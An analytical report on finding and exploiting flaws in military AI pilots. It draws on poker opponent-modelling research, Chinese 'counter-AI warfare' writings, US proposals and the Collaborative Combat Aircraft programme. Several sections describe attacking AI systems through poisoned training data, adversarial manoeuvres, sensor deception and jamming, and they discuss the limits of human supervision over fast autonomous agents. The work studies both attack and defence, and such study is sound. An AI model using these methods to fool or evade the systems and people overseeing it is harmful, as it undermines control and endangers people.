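Johanson and colleagues give one example of a player who has studied a poker program and expects its updated version to play three-quarters of its hands the same way. They tested the method on programs that play two-player limit Texas Hold'em, in which players bet on hidden cards and the size of each bet is fixed. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

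They first built strategies that relied completely on a model of one opponent, usually after recording 5 million of its hands. The strategy built to beat A60, a weak program, won 2,170 a hand from it. The six strategies built the same way to beat other programs were each so specialized for one opponent that they all lost to A60, even though an ordinary near-equilibrium strategy beat it by 93 a hand.

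The restricted response to A60 won only 582 against A60, but across eight opponents it won 78 on average, while the fully trusting version lost 142. Johanson and colleagues had set p for each opponent so that the strategy could lose no more than about 100 against a perfect opponent in a simplified version of the game.

Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, much like two versions of one policy. A fully trusting strategy built against S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for one built against S1239. The corresponding restricted responses won 105 and 111, so slightly reducing trust removed nearly all of the penalty for studying the wrong version. The gains were smaller against a third related program, S2298. The fully trusting strategies built for the other two lost to it, the restricted ones won 6 and 9, and the near-equilibrium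 strategy, which did not try to exploit any opponent, won 17.

### Trusting what the data support

Those strategies needed far more data than an air force could collect. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 recorded games, relying more on the model could make a restricted response worse than playing the equilibrium. This happened because the method gave equal weight to every part of the model, including guesses about situations in which nobody had seen the opponent act.

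The corrected method sets the trust separately for each situation. In one version, the trust after n observations is n/(n + 1) of whatever maximum the player allows. It is half of the maximum after one observation and 91 per cent after ten. With no observations it is zero, so the player prepares for the worst. An analyst could treat an AI pilot the same way. If it has been seen in dozens of head-on approaches but never when low on fuel, the analyst could rely on its habits in head-on approaches and assume it flies competently when low on fuel. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded games, the corrected method gained very little, but it usually risked little too.

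The results also depended on which opponent the target program faced in the recordings. The older method produced nothing useful from a million games that the target played against itself, because whole branches of the game never came up. It did much better with recordings of games against a crude program that never folded, which forced the target into unusual situations. Watching an air force's AI pilots practise against one another may likewise miss situations that probing them may bring about.

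*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds two checks. The program exploits a habit only when the evidence shows that the habit differs from equilibrium play by more than ten percentage points, using a statistical test that allows for repeated checks of the data. Before using a new strategy, the program also calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount is over a set limit. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the program's winnings but can't push its average risk past the limit.

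In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the program's strategies stayed within a risk limit of 0.15 chips a hand, while a simple blend that used the same observations risked 2.04. But Li and Huang found that in a larger version of the game, short matches often ended before the program had confirmed any habit in its opponent. Their main matches lasted 800 hands, with the first check after 40. An air force would probably face this shortage of evidence all the time. The limit applies to the average over many hands, so it offers little protection to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

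Careful calculation can't always find a tradeoff as favorable as the one in rock-paper-scissors. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) examines matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. It measures how far a strategy falls short of the best possible result when its belief about the opponent is right, and how far it falls short when the belief is as wrong as it can be. For the best strategies, these two shortfalls add up to 2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. In this game, the simple blend is already as good as any other strategy. An attacker who can only attack or stay home may be in a similar position, while one with several ways to attack has more room to find a hedge that gives up little.

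Other extensions deal with conditions that real wars don't meet. *Best of Both Worlds (2025)* proves that a player can exploit weak strategies with essentially no expected risk, but only when the game is repeated. *Safe Equilibrium (2022)* extends restricted responses to games with several players and to games where one side's gain isn't the other's loss, such as when two air forces both prefer to avoid a wider war.

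All these methods also need a safe strategy to fall back on. That strategy is obvious in rock-paper-scissors, but nobody has calculated one for air combat. For large games, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) suggests instead taking the best strategy available, estimating its worst possible result, and exploiting the opponent only in ways that can't lead to anything worse. For an air force, that strategy would be its ordinary tactics, and its commanders would need an honest estimate of how badly those could go against an AI pilot that made no mistakes.

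## Doctrine for fighting an enemy's AI: China and the United States

Chinese military writers have discussed the weaknesses of AI in war for years. PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data remain vulnerable to poisoned data. PLA Daily (2021) quoted Sun Tzu in an article on drone warfare and urged commanders to study the strengths and weaknesses of both sides before fighting. In May 2025 the newspaper described a broader idea, which English-language accounts call "counter-AI warfare" or "anti-AI warfare".

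### Three targets

According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the newspaper divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable way to defeat it.

Attacks on data change what the AI takes in. A unit might coat a vehicle to alter its radar echo, or fit it with devices that copy another vehicle's heat and engine vibration. An attacker might also add corrupted examples to the AI's training data. Attacks on algorithms use misleading inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power include missile strikes and cyberattacks on data centres, and floods of electromagnetic noise that make an enemy's computers process useless signals.

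These attacks were not designed for use against AI pilots, and some would affect one only indirectly. An AI pilot carries its policy on board, so it would keep flying if a missile hit a data centre. But the strike could delay retraining, giving the attacker longer to use an exploit.

Corrupting the training data would be difficult if the AI pilot learned entirely in a closed simulator. If developers also used recordings of real encounters, the enemy would have some influence over the data by choosing how to fly. It could adopt a false habit in peacetime, let the developers train the AI against it, and drop it when war began.

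### Testing and confusing an algorithm

The proposals for attacking algorithms come closest to what an opponent of an AI pilot would do. Defense One summarises commentary by PLA analysts who urge planners to test how an enemy's algorithms make decisions. The analysts also suggest scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms and manoeuvring in unexpected ways that don't fit the patterns the algorithms learned in training.

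Defense One doesn't say whether the analysts would probe aircraft in flight or run a captured copy of the AI, which would allow far more trials. Scrambling signals wouldn't affect aircraft that fly without them, such as the later V2U drones.

The advice to manoeuvre unexpectedly is probably too simple. The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked fell over when it faced a trained adversary, but it almost always beat blockers that moved at random. An AI pilot may likewise respond competently to an enemy pilot who zigzags towards it, even if zigzagging was rare in its training. The enemy pilot would also be giving up well-practised tactics for ones unfamiliar to both sides. The advice becomes much more useful once testing has found a manoeuvre that the AI pilot handles badly.

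Defense One also describes attacks that break an AI's "reward" signals and draw it into fruitless searches. A frozen policy receives no reward in flight, so an attack on reward would work only against a system that keeps learning in service or scores possible plans before choosing one. An attack on search could make a program that looks ahead, as KataGo does, waste time on bad lines of play, but it wouldn't affect a policy that converts its inputs directly into an action without searching.

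Some Chinese research could help with the testing. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals with links to the PLA. The articles included work on recognising flight patterns, identifying an enemy radar's mode, and predicting an uncrewed aircraft's intended action. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University studied how to make such predictions about uncrewed aircraft, partly so that defenders could tell attack drones from decoys and avoid wasting weapons on the decoys. A program that could predict an AI pilot's next move from its track would give an opponent a useful start, but the opponent would still have to find out which of its own moves could cause the AI to make a mistake.

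Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, describe seven PLA Daily articles from May 2025 on the use of data in war. One calls for "anti-AI warfare" because its writers expect the United States to rely heavily on AI. Another recommends analysing an enemy step by step, quantifying its vulnerabilities and modelling its likely actions. That method could apply to an AI pilot, but it could apply equally well to other targets, such as an artillery brigade.

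### Exercises with decoys and drones

Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a desert training ground in northern China, in which the Blue Force fired at night on what it took to be the Red Force's artillery. The strike seemed to succeed, but when Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already knocked out more than half of Blue's firing units.

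Red's commander had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked out these false targets, and Blue revealed the positions of its own guns by firing at them. An enemy might similarly benefit from getting an AI pilot to fire at a decoy, because a launch uses up a missile and can help reveal the aircraft's position.

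The exercise shows that PLA units practise deceiving a force that uses AI to find targets, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI itself. "AI-assisted" could mean that a program chose the targets, or only that it highlighted likely ones for an officer to check. Decoys fooled human gunners long before computers were involved, and the account does not compare Blue's results with those of a force without AI. To show how much difference the targeting program made, the controllers would have needed to repeat the same night with it switched off.

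In a second example, a PLA Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023, and the pilots had to tell them apart. The crews were practising how to avoid being deceived, though they could also have learned which decoys are convincing. The drill took place almost two years before the May 2025 articles, so it can't have been a response to them.

More recent drills have concentrated on destroying drones. In *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, Feng (2026) reports a live-fire exercise by a brigade of the 75th Group Army. Radar detected a dense swarm flying very low. The brigade used lasers to dazzle the drones and microwaves to break up their formation, then sent up interceptor drones and fired anti-aircraft guns at those that got through. None of this required knowing how the drones made decisions. A military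 that can shoot down a drone cheaply has less reason to study its software, although that may not hold for a fast combat aircraft armed with long-range missiles.

None of the published accounts of the three exercises describes an AI pilot as the target. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) reports that PLA brigades were still experimenting with counter-drone measures in November 2026, and that analysts saw a risk of units duplicating one another's work. Duplication would especially hinder the study of an AI pilot, because observations are scarce and an analyst needs all of them in one place.

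### What Chinese writers expect in the air

Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defense University, forecast in January that drones and the technology for stopping them would develop together like a spear and a shield. They expected cheap drones to get through advanced defences by attacking in large numbers, and drones to become a normal weapon against other drones. They also expected "algorithm confrontation" to matter more. Their forecast covers all uncrewed forces, and they don't say how one side would find a flaw in the other's algorithm.

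An article from the same month is more specific about sensors. According to Chinascope's *People's Daily*, it claims that older electronic-warfare systems, which compare signals with a stored list, can take hours to analyse an unfamiliar radar, and that AI can do it in seconds. If that is right, it would weaken the case for reserve modes, because a radar signal kept secret for years might surprise an enemy for less than a minute. The enemy would still have to work out how to jam or deceive the radar, so the owner could keep some advantage for longer.

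The same article describes AI that generates false targets realistic enough to mislead radar, communications and guidance systems together, so that an opponent wastes its weapons. RAND's earlier experiments found no attack that could fool several kinds of sensor at once, and the article presents no test showing that anyone has since done so. The article also lists defences, including rapid frequency changes and backup communication links.

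PLA writers have the same worries about their own AI. Wang and colleagues found articles about hidden backdoors and about enemies who might mislead Chinese systems with fake signals, maps and videos. Other authors feared that AI would make mistakes so unlike human ones that users would overlook them. KataGo's failure to protect large rings of stones is a good example of such a mistake. Wang and colleagues also cite Chinese research on the shortage of real data for complex air combat, which developers try to offset with simulated data. An AI pilot trained that way could have the same gaps as an American one.

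According to Defense One, PLA Daily proposed in April 2025 using deception in simulations and war games to train commanders to recognise and overrule bad advice from AI. Such training could help an officer who has several minutes to consider a list of targets, but it would be much less useful to someone supervising an AI pilot that makes ten decisions a second.

### American proposals

In a March 2025 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, an American defence news outlet, Chuck de Caro called for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. De Caro, a former researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, takes the idea from the Second World War, when British bombers dropped strips of aluminium foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The foil worked because the British understood how radar detected aircraft, and they didn't need to know how any particular operator made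 decisions.

Several of the proposals have little to do with AI pilots. One is to give secret weapons misleading names, so that a Chinese language model searching for them returns irrelevant results. Another is to burn out an AI system's chips with high-power microwaves, which de Caro says can work at about three miles, but a fighter that launches missiles from 25 miles away would have little reason to come that close.

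The most relevant proposal starts from Conway's law, named after the computer scientist Melvin Conway and dating from the 1960s. Under this rule, organisations tend to design systems that are structured like their own lines of communication. De Caro adds that a more dogmatic design team leaves more opportunities for sabotage, and suggests that a specialist in how the PLA communicates should lead computer scientists in reproducing its habits and looking for the resulting flaws.

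A version of this could plausibly happen with an AI pilot. Suppose one company writes the radar software and another trains the policy. When the radar loses a target, its software keeps reporting a predicted position for five seconds, but the second company assumes that every reported position is a new measurement. An enemy flying at 300 metres per second could turn sharply as the radar lost it and, within those five seconds, be more than a kilometre from the position the AI pilot is using. Neither company would have made an obvious mistake in its own part. An opponent who knew how the developers had divided the work would know to test the boundary between the two programs.

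But it would not know that the flaw existed. De Caro's main example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and female Asian popes. De Caro blames dogma among Gemini's programmers, but inferred this only after the public had exposed the failure by asking Gemini for pictures. Predicting a flaw from an organisation's structure is much harder. PHANG-MAN's developers knew their own organisation and training choices in full, yet could only suspect why their program broke off its attacks early.

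Other American publications address the broader subject. An article from the US National Defense University's publisher, NDU Press (2026), describes an accelerating competition to use analytical software in operations and to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics". *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that the United States develop ways to deceive Chinese sensors. These are researchers' proposals, not orders to American forces. The official programmes listed by Defense One are mainly meant to test and protect American AI. The nearest official guidance on attacking an enemy's AI may be JP 3-85, an older doctrine on electromagnetic warfare that covers probing an enemy's electronic systems but was not written for learned policies.

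Comparable texts from Russia, Ukraine and the rest of Europe are harder to find. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares how Chinese and Russian writers think AI will affect military power, a wider subject than defeating an enemy's algorithm. Ukraine's examinations of captured drones are closer in practice to what the PLA analysts recommend, though they are not part of a named doctrine.

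### How much a published doctrine can prove

The Chinese texts may show that the PLA is organising itself to study enemy models. The theme has appeared in newspapers, journals and exercises over at least five years. Defense Priorities' *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) quotes Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, who said that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". Defense One also found a Chinese company that advertises inflatable decoys of radar vehicles, with moving parts, and another that sells software that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model. The company markets the software for defence, but an attacker with a copy of an enemy's model could use the same method.

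A more sceptical reading is that the texts mostly describe aspirations. Wang and colleagues found many reports of Chinese units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion, and no publicised results, on using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Morris and colleagues note that the May 2025 articles themselves describe problems with incompatible equipment, data that units don't share, and officers who rely on intuition. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese experts were worried in 2024 about how the PLA collected data and tested its systems, which it would also need to do well to find a reliable exploit in an enemy's AI.

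Another limit is China's lack of recent combat experience. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) says that the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979 and uses AI-supported war games partly as a replacement. In a war game against an American AI pilot, the PLA would be practicing against a substitute model, which may be a poor match for the real one. China can also learn from other countries' wars. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the fighting in Ukraine the most systematic by any outside power, but says that China is limited by not taking part.

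The missing results are weak evidence too, because Chinese media rarely cover weapons and tactics in as much detail as logistics. The United States kept its 1968 tests of the borrowed MiG-21 secret, so someone who read only published American doctrine would not have learned about them. A military that had found a serious flaw in an enemy's AI pilot would have an even stronger reason to keep it secret.

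An article should change an analyst's mind only slightly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a military has a working programme to study enemy AI pilots. Articles take little effort to write, so perhaps 80 per cent of militaries with a programme would publish one, and 60 per cent of those without. Finding an article then multiplies the odds by 80/60 and raises the estimate to 36 per cent. More articles in the same official newspaper add even less, since they tend to repeat the same ideas.

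Suppose the analyst finds a contract for a simulator of one foreign AI pilot. If 20 per cent of militaries with a programme would let such a contract become public, and 2 per cent of the others would have one for a different purpose, the odds rise tenfold and the estimate goes from 30 to 81 per cent. CSET has reviewed the PLA's published requests to AI suppliers. Many had small budgets and short timelines, which suggests experiments. Some were for software to combine data and help officers choose targets, which the PLA would want whether or not it was studying anyone's AI pilot.

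## Protecting a fleet that shares software: Collaborative Combat Aircraft

An air force that wanted to study American AI pilots would probably start with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because there will be many of them and they will share much of their software. The US Air Force has several ways to make an exploit harder to find or to limit how many aircraft it affects. Most of these methods also make the aircraft harder to test, or harder for friendly crews to predict.

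### The programme in December 2026

The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The test aircraft have a Y prefix, as in YFQ-42A. The first production aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

Testing sped up in the autumn. In early October an F-22 fighter pilot took control of a Fury in flight for the first time, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving high-level directives, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. On 26 October two Furies flew in formation over a Nevada test range and practised coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range.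 Both ran Shield AI's Hivemind software, as Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) describes in *FQ-44A Fury*. In late November a Vengeance fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that American fighters already carry, from an internal bay, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. These accounts report completed manoeuvres and a launch, but no result from a fight against an opponent who was trying to win.

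In early December, two Vengeances and two Furies flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls this their largest evaluation so far. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Air Force withheld details of the journey for security reasons, but people who follow aircraft online had already spotted all four. Neither type can refuel in the air, so observers could infer a rough minimum range from the trip of about 1,785 miles, but almost nothing about how the aircraft fight.

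### What the aircraft have in common

Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he explains that all versions share an "autonomy core" built to a government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The standard separates the software from the aircraft, much as a phone's operating system lets the same app run on different phones. In theory, an agent written for the Vengeance could also fly a Fury, or an aircraft belonging to the Navy or an ally.

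Aircraft that share a software standard can still have different policies, because two companies can write very different AI pilots that receive the same kinds of message and send the same kinds of command. But the standard makes it easy to copy a policy to many types of aircraft, and a fault in the core could affect every AI pilot that runs on it.

When the core first flew one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold a height and speed inside an area on a map and work out which way to turn to stay there. This would have been easy for a conventional autopilot, but the agent made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance. Search concludes that how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt better to a different mission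 in a rectangle than to the same mission in an area of another shape.

Search therefore recommends that the Air Force rely on measurement. An agent's behaviour comes from a trained model working on its inputs, so engineers can measure its tendencies even when it looks random. Simulators could produce a heat map of how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators could compare the day's expected conditions with those the agent trained in. Search also recommends one manual for everyone who supervises agents, so that if a unit works out why an agent cuts a corner of its patrol area, it can pass the answer to the whole fleet.

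An enemy could try to draw the same map. Suppose the map covers five distances, four heights, three levels of sensor quality and two fuel states, which makes 120 combinations. The owner can simulate each one 1,000 times and measure a 10 per cent failure rate to within about two percentage points. An enemy with 60 recorded encounters has, on average, one for every two combinations, and often can't tell which combination an encounter belongs to.

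The enemy, however, needs only one combination in which the AI pilot reliably fails, whereas the owner has to worry about all of them. If several services and allies fly the same agent, the enemy can also combine its observations of them all. Five air forces that each meet its aircraft ten times a year give it 50 observations of one policy instead of ten observations of each of five. The owner's finished map would also be well worth stealing, since its worst squares show the enemy which combinations to exploit.

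### The case that AI pilots are not ready

The most thorough published criticism of the programme came from four Air Force officers, Browne, Harp and two colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Ready, Fire, Aim*, argued that the service was planning around technology that did not work yet and might not for a long time. They accept that AI could be useful in air combat, but they object to buying large numbers of autonomous fighters before anyone has shown that the aircraft can cope with confusing sensor data, unfamiliar situations and an enemy who tries to fool them.

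Browne and colleagues consider perception the most neglected problem. Fighter pilots' displays sometimes show friends as enemies, show aircraft that don't exist, or miss real ones. A good pilot notices when the picture doesn't make sense and looks for more information. The AlphaDogfight programs never had to, because the simulator supplied the position of everything. Browne and colleagues add that the X-62A's opponents continuously sent it their own positions during its dogfights. They also caught the Air Force overstating what the aircraft had done, in a press release claiming that nobody touched the controls at any point during Frank Kendall's flight in May 2024. The AI flew only certain parts of the flight and could not take off or land, and the Air Force corrected the release after the officers asked about it.

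Later flights partly answer this. The X-62A's intercepts in April 2026 used a real infrared sensor, so such tests no longer avoid perception altogether. But following one training jet that isn't hiding is much easier than sorting real aircraft from many decoys and false tracks. Emerald Flag may show more about how the aircraft handle many contacts at once, if the Air Force publishes anything about it.

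The officers complain that hardly any data exists. The last two documented American kills of crewed fighters came in 1999 and 2017. Simulators can supply only what their builders already know, which leaves out whatever the enemy has kept secret. Browne and colleagues compare this to a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to another hospital, where the lighting, the patients and the way staff took pictures differed.

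One weakness in this argument is that an AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning creates its own practice fights, so it doesn't need a library of real ones to learn to fly and shoot. The X-62A and the Gripen E show that a policy trained this way can control a real fighter, but they can't show whether the simulated enemy resembled a real one. An enemy with a good reserve mode would make sure the two differed, so the officers seem to be right on this point.

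Browne and colleagues illustrate AI's fragility with stickers that made an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, and attacks that made programs mislabel up to 64 per cent of military vehicles in radar images. They also describe Marines who got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box or turning somersaults. However, they wrongly credit amateur players with the 97 per cent win rate that the trained program achieved against KataGo. This error makes crude tricks by untrained people look more effective than they were.

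More recent research mostly supports them on this point. KataGo's defenders failed to fix its weakness permanently, and in 2026 Fan and colleagues drove a real robot off its track with attacks they had prepared on a substitute model. No published experiment has done anything similar to an AI pilot in flight, so outsiders don't know whether one would resist such attacks better.

### Driverless cars, a year and a half later

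Browne and colleagues relied heavily on the example of driverless cars. They argued that software was unlikely to manage an air battle if it couldn't do a job that some 16-year-olds do. Companies had spent more than $100 billion on driverless cars since 2010, they wrote, but Waymo and its rival Cruise still hadn't successfully deployed fully autonomous vehicles, even in carefully mapped cities.

That comparison now supports the other side at least as well, because perception that looked like a barrier in 2025 was good enough for a large commercial service the next year. Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

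Unusual situations still cause trouble. California barred Waymo from freeways that same month after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. One would expect cars that share a policy and receive similar inputs to make the same mistake, and here several did so without an adversary trying to cause it. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

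Waymo could keep its cars on city streets while engineers worked on the freeway problem. An air force can likewise keep its AI pilots out of situations they handle badly, but an enemy who notices this can choose to fight in those situations.

### One crewed fighter, several aircraft

Human supervision is the most obvious safeguard, and the Air Force has changed its mind about how closely humans should supervise the aircraft. In early 2023, senior leaders wanted aircraft that could work on their own when an enemy jammed their communications. By late 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force was saying the aircraft would stay under tight control, within line of sight, and would return home by default if they lost contact. Browne and colleagues call this tethering and think it gives up the main benefit of autonomy.

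Assigning more uncrewed aircraft to each crewed fighter also makes that fighter a better target. Trevithick notes that proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter. If 24 uncrewed aircraft go into battle with eight per fighter, there are only three fighters, and shooting one down takes a third of the uncrewed force out of the fight. With three per fighter, there are eight fighters, and losing one removes an eighth. The smaller ratio limits the damage from losing a fighter but puts more pilots at risk for the same number of uncrewed aircraft.

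An enemy could use jamming to exploit the rule that sends the aircraft home when the radio fails. The rule is hand-written and was announced in public, so the enemy wouldn't need to study a neural network to make the aircraft leave. The Air Force may have changed the rule since 2024. The alternative is to let the aircraft keep fighting alone, but then nobody can step in if an enemy has found a flaw in the neural network's policy.

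The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of these aircraft to one another, according to Trevithick, so the loss of one fighter need not mean the loss of its whole group. That works only if another operator has a working link and attention to spare. Attention may be the harder requirement to meet. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned at the start of December that the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. The four officers had predicted a similar problem.

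A supervisor may also be too slow. Search describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who is too busy flying at top speed towards an enemy to give more than one command every five minutes. An AI pilot that acts ten times a second makes 3,000 decisions between those commands. People will keep control of targets and weapons, so the human pilot can still refuse to approve a shot, but can't correct each turn the AI makes.

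Even an attentive supervisor has to recognise that something is wrong before intervening. Search argues that crews should stop treating every surprise as a malfunction, because the reason to buy an agent is that it finds solutions people wouldn't think of. This makes sense for an aircraft on patrol, but an AI pilot that an enemy has drawn into a mistake will also do something surprising, and a crew trained to give it the benefit of the doubt may wait longer to intervene. Search proposes using the agent's measured reliability in those conditions to judge how likely a surprise is to be an error. That should catch ordinary errors, but it helps less when an enemy has found a situation in which the owner never measured the agent's reliability.

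### How fast the software can change

Frequent updates shorten the time for which an exploit works. Suppose an enemy needs 12 days after each update to obtain the new policy and adapt its attack. If the owner updates every 30 days, the attack works for the last 18, or 60 per cent of the time. With updates every 15 days, it works for three, or 20 per cent. Updating every 12 days would leave the attack no time to work, provided that each update broke it. KataGo's retraining suggests that updates often wouldn't, and updating faster doesn't help against an old attack that still works without being adapted.

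Updates can also introduce faults, and every aircraft in the fleet receives them. Search points out that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still go wrong if the latest software update had a bug. If each update has a 2 per cent chance of adding a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 22 per cent with 12 updates and 38 per cent with 24.

Testing keeps that percentage down but takes time. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI pilot fails less than 1 per cent of the time in one kind of situation, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure. A simulator can run those in about an hour. Doing them in the air would take 30 flights, at about ten set-ups a flight, and an owner with 120 kinds of situation to check could never make the roughly 3,600 flights required. So how quickly the owner can safely update the AI pilot depends mostly on how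 far they trust the simulator.

There is no known public figure for the time between finding a flaw in a policy and having a tested fix on every aircraft. Published figures measure the time taken to reach autonomous or semi-autonomous flight. Shield AI said that Hivemind helped Honeywell Aerospace reach autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54, according to Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*. The Navy needed 16 months to have target drones fly an autonomous mission out of sight of their remote operator, according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command. Anduril's Fury made its first semi-autonomous flight 556 days after the Air Force chose the company to build prototypes, according to a company statement reposted by MilitaryLeak (2026).

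Loading a new policy need not take long, since the X-62A's crew could switch between versions of an agent in flight. Engineers can also keep the policy separate from the flight-control software that holds the aircraft steady. The Navy did roughly this with its target drones, checking their control laws and basic behaviour in August before giving them a mission. If the flight-control software enforces safe limits on every command from the policy, the owner may need to retest only the policy after a change. Those limits protect against crashes but don't prevent bad tactics.

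The Air Force is also trying to shorten the approval. In June 2025 it set up an Experimental Operations Unit so operators could work out how to use the aircraft. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, described "learning and iterating ideas rather than worrying about validation and verification" of requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. Jensen didn't mention the formal operational test that most new aircraft go through, and another official told reporters that the omission was deliberate. The Air Force's independent testers have watched one of the unit's exercises under a new, faster procedure, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The testers hope such exercises can inform decisions much earlier than the normal process does.

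This could get fixes to the fleet sooner. It could also let through rare flaws that formal testing is meant to find, because operators who are learning to work with an aircraft have little reason to try to make it fail.

### Two companies' software in one aircraft

In February 2026 a Fury flew with two AI programs on board. Chomsky reports in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes flight with dual mission autonomy software* that the aircraft took off, flew itself to a set point and activated Hivemind there. Later in the flight it switched to Lattice, Anduril's own program. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that it used both programs to complete a range of test points meant to represent combat.

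The companies presented the flight as proof that the common standard works, but it also matters for protecting the fleet. If half the fleet runs each program, an exploit against one may fail against the other. An enemy can't tell from the shape of a Fury which program is flying it, and the program could change during a fight. If the owner found a flaw in one program, it could switch to the other while engineers fixed it. The second program would be like the spare models in RAND's experiment, except that separate teams wrote the two programs.

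Diversity doesn't reduce the average loss, though. Suppose a fleet has 100 aircraft and each policy has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw an enemy can find and use. The last row below assumes that half of that risk comes from flaws common to both programs.

| Fleet of 100 aircraft | None exposed | 50 exposed | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Two policies with unrelated flaws | 81% | 18% | 1% |
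| Two policies with some flaws in common | 85% | 9% | 5% |

In every row of the table, the enemy can exploit ten aircraft on average. With two policies, the enemy is more likely to find an exploit, but much less likely to find one that works on the whole fleet. An owner that could survive losing half its aircraft but not all of them should prefer two policies. Having two also discourages a weaker enemy that is counting on one great success on the first day.

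How much the owner gains depends on how different the two programs are. They may have trained against the same simulated enemy missiles, because both companies got their estimates from the same intelligence. They use the same sensors and core, so an outdated target position could mislead both. Evidence from other fields is mixed. The program that beat KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, but a single attack worked on five separately trained traffic controllers.

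Adding and testing the second program takes considerable work. After the Air Force chose Shield AI as a supplier through a competitive evaluation, engineers from Anduril and Shield AI spent several months fitting Hivemind to the Fury, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). The company says the common standard made this unusually fast. Testers must then check both programs after every change to the aircraft, and check what happens if the aircraft switches programs at a bad moment, such as during a hard turn or just after a missile launch.

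### Varied and hidden behaviour

An owner can get some of the same benefit from one supplier by training several policies with different rewards and practice opponents, or by having one policy vary its choices. Both methods make an observer's recordings less useful, but they also make it harder for crewed fighters to operate nearby. Search notes that an agent that saves a pilot's life by distracting an opponent could also cause a collision with a friendly aircraft, and a pilot who doesn't know which policy a wingman is running is less likely to keep out of its way.

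The owner could vary only the details an enemy would plan around. In a hypothetical example, an AI pilot turns away from a threat at a random distance between 32 and 38 kilometres, but always turns away from the crewed fighter's side and never comes within a kilometre of the fighter. The enemy can't plan around an exact distance, while the friendly pilot still knows which way the aircraft will turn. But an enemy who noticed that the aircraft always turns away from the crewed fighter's side would learn which side the fighter was on.

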